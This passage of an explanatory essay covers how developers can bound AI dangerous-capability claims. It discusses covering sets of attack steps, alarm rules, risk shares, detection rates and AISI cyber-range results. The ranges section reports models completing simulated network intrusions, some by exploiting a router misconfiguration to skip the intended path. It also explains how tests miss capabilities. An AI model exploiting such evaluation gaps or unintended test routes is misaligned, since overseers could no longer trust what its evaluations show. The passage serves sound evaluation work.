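Suppose the owner unbricks his window because Room 2 gets stuffy. The three routes to the safe again have no step in common, so the analyst can't say that the thief needs any one ability. She can still make four weaker claims. With extra tests, she can find a few steps that together cover every listed route. With data on how attackers behave, she can estimate how much of the risk depends on one step, and with figures for dangerous models, she can estimate the probability that a thief (or an AI model) is dangerous. She can also test the whole attack at once, but this requires a realistic target that may take months to build.

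### Covering every route with a few steps

In the building, "camera off" and the window form a covering set. Against the listed routes, it is as good as a necessary step.

A thief who can't switch off the camera may still climb through the window, so the analyst has to show that he would fail at both. She needs a separate test for each step, and separate evidence that nobody else could do that step for him. If she is 90 percent sure of each failure, and her doubts are independent, she is only 81 percent sure of both.

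The building has two other covering sets with no unnecessary steps: the window, the insider and either key 1 or key 2. Each takes three tests instead of two, but the analyst sometimes needs one of them. Suppose the thief is using an AI model for help, and his cousin can switch off the camera. The thief doesn't need the model for that step, so the analyst should first delete "camera off" from every route. What remains is both keys, or the insider, or the window. A model that failed on the camera and the window could still help him get both keys, so she has to test the insider, the window and one of the keys. If he can also climb through the window without help, that route has no steps left to test, and no test of the model can rule out the theft.

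Covering sets are easier to revise than necessity claims when someone finds a new attack route. A route that avoids a "necessary" step makes the necessity claim false, but if a route avoids a covering set, the analyst can add one step from that route and test it.

### Finding a small covering set

An easy method is to pick the step that appears on the most routes, cross those routes off, and repeat until no routes are left. In the building example, this gives "camera off" and then the window, which is the best answer.

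Starting with the step that covers the most routes can also waste tests. Suppose there are six routes. Step A is on routes 1, 2 and 3, step B is on routes 4, 5 and 6, and step C is on routes 1, 2, 4 and 5. This method picks C first because it covers four routes. It then needs A for route 3 and B for route 6, which makes three tests, although A and B alone would cover all six routes.

To be certain of finding the smallest set, the analyst may have to check a great many combinations. With 60 steps, there are about 524,000 sets of four or fewer, which a computer can check quickly by withholding the steps in each set and evaluating the attack tree once per set. But there are about 53 trillion sets of exactly fifteen. Finding the smallest set is known as the hitting set problem. It is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, although optimization software often solves moderately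 large examples.

If no step appears in two places in the tree, the analyst can use a shortcut. She counts each basic step as 1. At an OR she adds the children's numbers, because she has to block every alternative. At an AND she takes the smallest number, because blocking one child is enough. For the kill chain with seven stages and five techniques per stage, this gives 5, the number of techniques in one stage, all of which she has to block.

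If she tries the shortcut on a tree that lists the building's three routes separately, she gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 instead of 2, because she counts "camera off" twice. Nicoletti and colleagues likewise note that their framework handles measures such as the cost of the cheapest attack, but not the cost of defending against all attacks.

The smallest set isn't always the best, because four steps with reliable tests may support a stronger claim than two steps that nobody knows how to measure.

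### When should the alarm sound?

A developer can also use a covering set as an alarm. The cautious rule is to raise the alarm when a model passes the test for any step in the set. If the tests work and the route list is complete, this rule catches every dangerous model. It will also flag many harmless models that can do a step in the set but can't complete any route, just as a thief who can switch off the camera but can't get any keys can't open the safe.

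Suppose each of the five abilities in the building example (key 1, key 2, insider, camera, window) is independently present in 20 percent of thieves. The alarm then sounds for 36 percent of thieves, but only about 24 percent of thieves can complete a route, so roughly a third of the alarms are false. The share of false alarms is much higher for longer attacks. In the seven-stage kill chain, if a model has a 20 percent chance of managing each technique, an alarm on the five delivery techniques sounds 67 percent of the time, but the model can complete a whole route only about 6 percent of the time.

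The stricter rule is to sound the alarm only when a model has passed every step of some route. With perfect tests, this removes the false alarms. But the developer has to test many more steps, and each test is another chance to miss something. If each test misses an existing ability 10 percent of the time, a model with exactly one working technique for each of the seven stages sets off the strict alarm only about 48 percent of the time (0.9^7), compared with 90 percent for the cautious alarm.

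The strict rule also gives no advance warning, because the model can already carry out the attack by the time the rule triggers. It also fails if someone else supplies a step, unless the developer has already removed that step from the routes.

A developer can use both rules for different decisions. When a model passes any step in the covering set, she tests the other steps on the routes that include it. When the model is one step short of a complete route, she adds safeguards or holds back the release. The Frontier Model Forum says that missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than running extra tests, which is a reason to accept false alarms at the first stage.

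### Claiming a share of the risk

If the analyst can't afford to test a whole covering set, she can estimate how much of the risk depends on one step. Reliability engineers have a measure for this, called Fussell-Vesely importance after the engineers J. B. Fussell and W. E. Vesely. They use it with fault trees, in which a minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that brings the system down, much as a minimal attack is a smallest combination of steps that succeeds. For a step x, the measure is

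FV(x) = P(the attacker completes a route that includes x) / P(the harm occurs)

Suppose that of 100 break-ins, 80 use one of the camera routes and 20 use the window. "Camera off" then has an importance of 0.8 and the window 0.2. If 50 of the 80 camera-route break-ins used both keys and 30 used an insider, key 1 and key 2 each score 0.5 and the insider scores 0.3. The five scores add up to 2.3 because each break-in counts towards every step it involved, so a report that presents them as shares of a whole will mislead its readers.

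A necessary step always scores 1, but an unnecessary step can also score 1 if the records contain no attack that avoided it.

If nobody can switch off the camera any more, break-ins will fall from 100 to 20 only if the 80 blocked thieves give up. Adversaries often switch to another route, as Iraq did after the bombing of Osirak. If half of the blocked thieves get in through the window instead, there will be 20 + 40 = 60 break-ins, which is half the reduction predicted from the importance score.

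More generally, if F is the importance of the step and s is the share of blocked attackers who succeed another way, the fraction of the harm that remains is

1 − F(1 − s)

With F = 0.8, the analyst can promise to halve break-ins only if s is at most 0.375. She may have no good estimate of s, and s will probably rise as thieves learn about the window. Most medicine sellers in McCoy and colleagues' spam study switched banks after brand owners complained.

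F is also hard to estimate for AI. There is no record of 100 AI-assisted catastrophes, so the shares have to come from experts or from lesser incidents. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment relies on people identifying in advance the ways a system may fail, which makes it a poor fit for language models. They describe an adapted method that gives bands of risk instead of single figures and records the assumptions behind them. The analyst could likewise say that blocking the camera routes would prevent between 40 and 80 percent of break-ins, depending on how many thieves switch.

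A claim like this suits burglary, where halving the number of crimes would be a success, but it is much less comforting for a harm so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

### Claiming a probability

A precursor can be good evidence even if some dangerous models lack it. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, so that the prior probability of danger is 10 percent. Suppose the precursor is absent in 70 percent of the safe models, or 630 out of 900. What its absence shows then depends on how often dangerous models have it:

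| Dangerous models with the precursor | Dangerous models without it | Safe models without it | Chance that a model without it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 630 | 0% |
| 95% | 5 | 630 | 5 / 635 ≈ 0.8% |
| 80% | 20 | 630 | 20 / 650 ≈ 3.1% |

Only the first row describes a necessary precursor, but the second would still cut the evaluator's estimate from 10 percent to less than 1 percent.

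Suppose an expert tells her that another precursor is necessary, and she is 70 percent confident he is right. If he is wrong, she thinks only half of dangerous models would have it. Overall, she should expect a dangerous model to have it with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If 70 percent of safe models lack this precursor, a model without it has a 2.3 percent chance of being dangerous. That is nearly three times the risk when a model lacks the earlier indicator, which 95 percent of dangerous models have but nobody claimed was necessary. A well-measured correlation can therefore be more useful than a poorly supported claim of necessity.

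The result also depends on how many safe models lack the indicator. If only 10 percent of safe models lacked the 95 percent indicator, a model without it would still have a 5.3 percent chance of being dangerous, because almost every model would have the indicator and the few without it would include both safe and dangerous ones. The prior also makes a large difference. With the original figures but a prior of 50 percent, the absence of the 95 percent indicator leaves a 6.7 percent chance of danger, so a developer who publishes only the final number leaves out information readers need.

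The 95 percent is hard to measure because the evaluator needs to examine dangerous models, or models capable of a lesser harm that stands in for the real one. Suppose she finds 40 of these and 38 have the indicator. The true rate could plausibly be from about 83 to 99 percent, which puts the remaining chance of danger between about 0.1 and 2.6 percent. This range assumes that the next model will resemble the 40 she studied, but a new training method might produce a dangerous model without the indicator.

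Developers already rely on correlated indicators. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, they compare a new model's scores on general tests of science or reasoning with those of an earlier model they considered safe. If the new model does worse on all of these tests, they infer that it is probably no more dangerous. This inference doesn't require a high score in general science to be necessary for building a weapon. The Forum warns that a model may improve in a narrow area that matters for the threat without improving in general, so it suggests asking experts in that area.

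Tests can also miss an indicator that is present. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators estimate a model's danger from the most severe capability that any test detects. They also assume that a model fails every test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

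Let r be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. If r is constant and a model's true level is d units above the developer's threshold, the chance that the tests fail to show that it has crossed the threshold is

e^(−rd)

If r is 2, the tests miss a model half a unit past the threshold 37 percent of the time, and one a full unit past it 14 percent of the time. They will almost certainly miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold. If no tests cover the first unit above the threshold, every model in that gap will appear to be below the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore expect a delay between when a model becomes dangerous and when evaluators find out. They recommend combining tests near the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers.

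Their single scale is a strong simplification, since a model may do better on a hard task than on a simple one. But the calculation shows why we can't derive a probability of safety from a series of failed tests without an estimate of how often the tests miss.

### Testing the whole attack

The last alternative is to give a model the attacker's goal and see whether it succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a threat simulation assessment. The evaluator doesn't have to list the routes or decide which step is hardest, because the model can use any route the simulation allows.

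The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, an AI model has to steal data from a protected database in a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials and moving between machines, grouped into nine milestones. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack.

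AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three. By the summer, Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download, had also completed the range. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

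These averages are easy to misread. The later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that averages 16 steps is less than halfway there. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell from its progress whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan, as it explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

When a model gets stuck at one step, the test also doesn't show what it could have done at later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. It might have been very useful to a person who got it past that point. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

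Ten attempts are also too few to show that a model can't succeed. If its true success rate is 5 percent, it will fail all ten about 60 percent of the time. An attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Those 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, based on the roughly $85 that AISI gives for one long run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### What a fixed range leaves out

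The Last Ones contains an attack path planted by its designers. An evaluator who uses it doesn't have to list routes herself, but she still relies on the list the designers have in effect written. To avoid this, AISI built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted path. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Zero Energy took five months to build, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

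On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although it had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so a model's rank on one range is a poor guide to whether it will solve another.

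The designers of the Zero Energy cyber range meant attackers to break into the network's outer machines first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the designers had misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and skip the outer machines. An analyst working from the designers' plan would have called breaking into an outer machine a necessary step, but a model that couldn't do it might still have solved the range. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

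Some things missing from a range make the attack easier than it would be in real life. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' own defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

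Other omissions make the attack harder or remove routes altogether. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive, no cloud services and no internet access. The models worked alone, and AISI didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. These gaps matter most when a model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence that it couldn't break into this network by technical means, but they don't rule out that an attacker could have used it to write a convincing message to an employee.

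The Frontier Model Forum accepts that these simulations may be too expensive to run for every model. It suggests that developers might instead run them periodically to assess overall risk, then apply the result to representative models.

### Wording the claim

Whichever alternative a developer chooses, the published claim should name the actor, the outcome, the resources, the route list and the date. For a covering set, it might read:

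> As of 15 December 2026, an outsider with no security training, a budget of $1,000 and no other AI model can't use this model to copy files from the company's network by any of the 14 routes in version 3 of our list. This is because each route requires at least one step from a set we tested, and the model failed our tests of every step in that set.

The sentence is clumsy, but a reviewer would have to ask for any part that was left out. The words "by any of the 14 routes" matter most, because they limit the claim to the routes on the list. If the list is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an outside reviewer and give its version number.

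A developer should word her claim to fit her evidence, and none of the following kinds of evidence justifies the word "can't". If she has estimated a share of the risk, she can say that such attacks would succeed 40 to 80 percent less often. If she has used a correlated indicator, she can say that she puts the chance of danger between 0.1 and 2.6 percent, and give her prior. After an end-to-end test, she can say that the model did not succeed in 50 attempts on a named range, with a stated budget for each attempt.

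### When to reopen it

Since such claims expire, the developer should also say in advance which events will make her review the claim and what she will redo.

| Event | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a route that isn't on the list | Check whether the covering set includes one of its steps, and if not, add one and test it |
| The model gets an update, better tools or a larger budget | Run all the tests again |
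| Another model, a person or a service can now supply a step | Delete the step from the routes and find a new covering set |
| Attackers begin to use a different route | Recalculate the shares of risk |
| A model passes a test that evaluators expected it to fail | Review the prior and the estimate of how often the tests miss |
| The review date arrives | Check every assumption, including the reasons for removing routes |

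New attack routes can be cheap to find. In an experiment by AISI, a frontier model discovered that an ordinary user of a shared computing system could reach other users' data by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model fees. A developer could run a similar search before each review instead of waiting for an outsider to report a missing route.

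An update to an existing model can matter as much as a new product. Between April and May, Mythos Preview went from succeeding in three of ten attempts to six of ten on the same range, without a new name or a public launch. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, so a claim should identify the exact version tested.

The assumption that the attacker has "no other AI model" may be the first to fail. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, and its developer can't withdraw it. If that gap holds, a step that only one company's model could supply in December 2026 may be available to anyone by April 2027, so the claim above should be reviewed by then.
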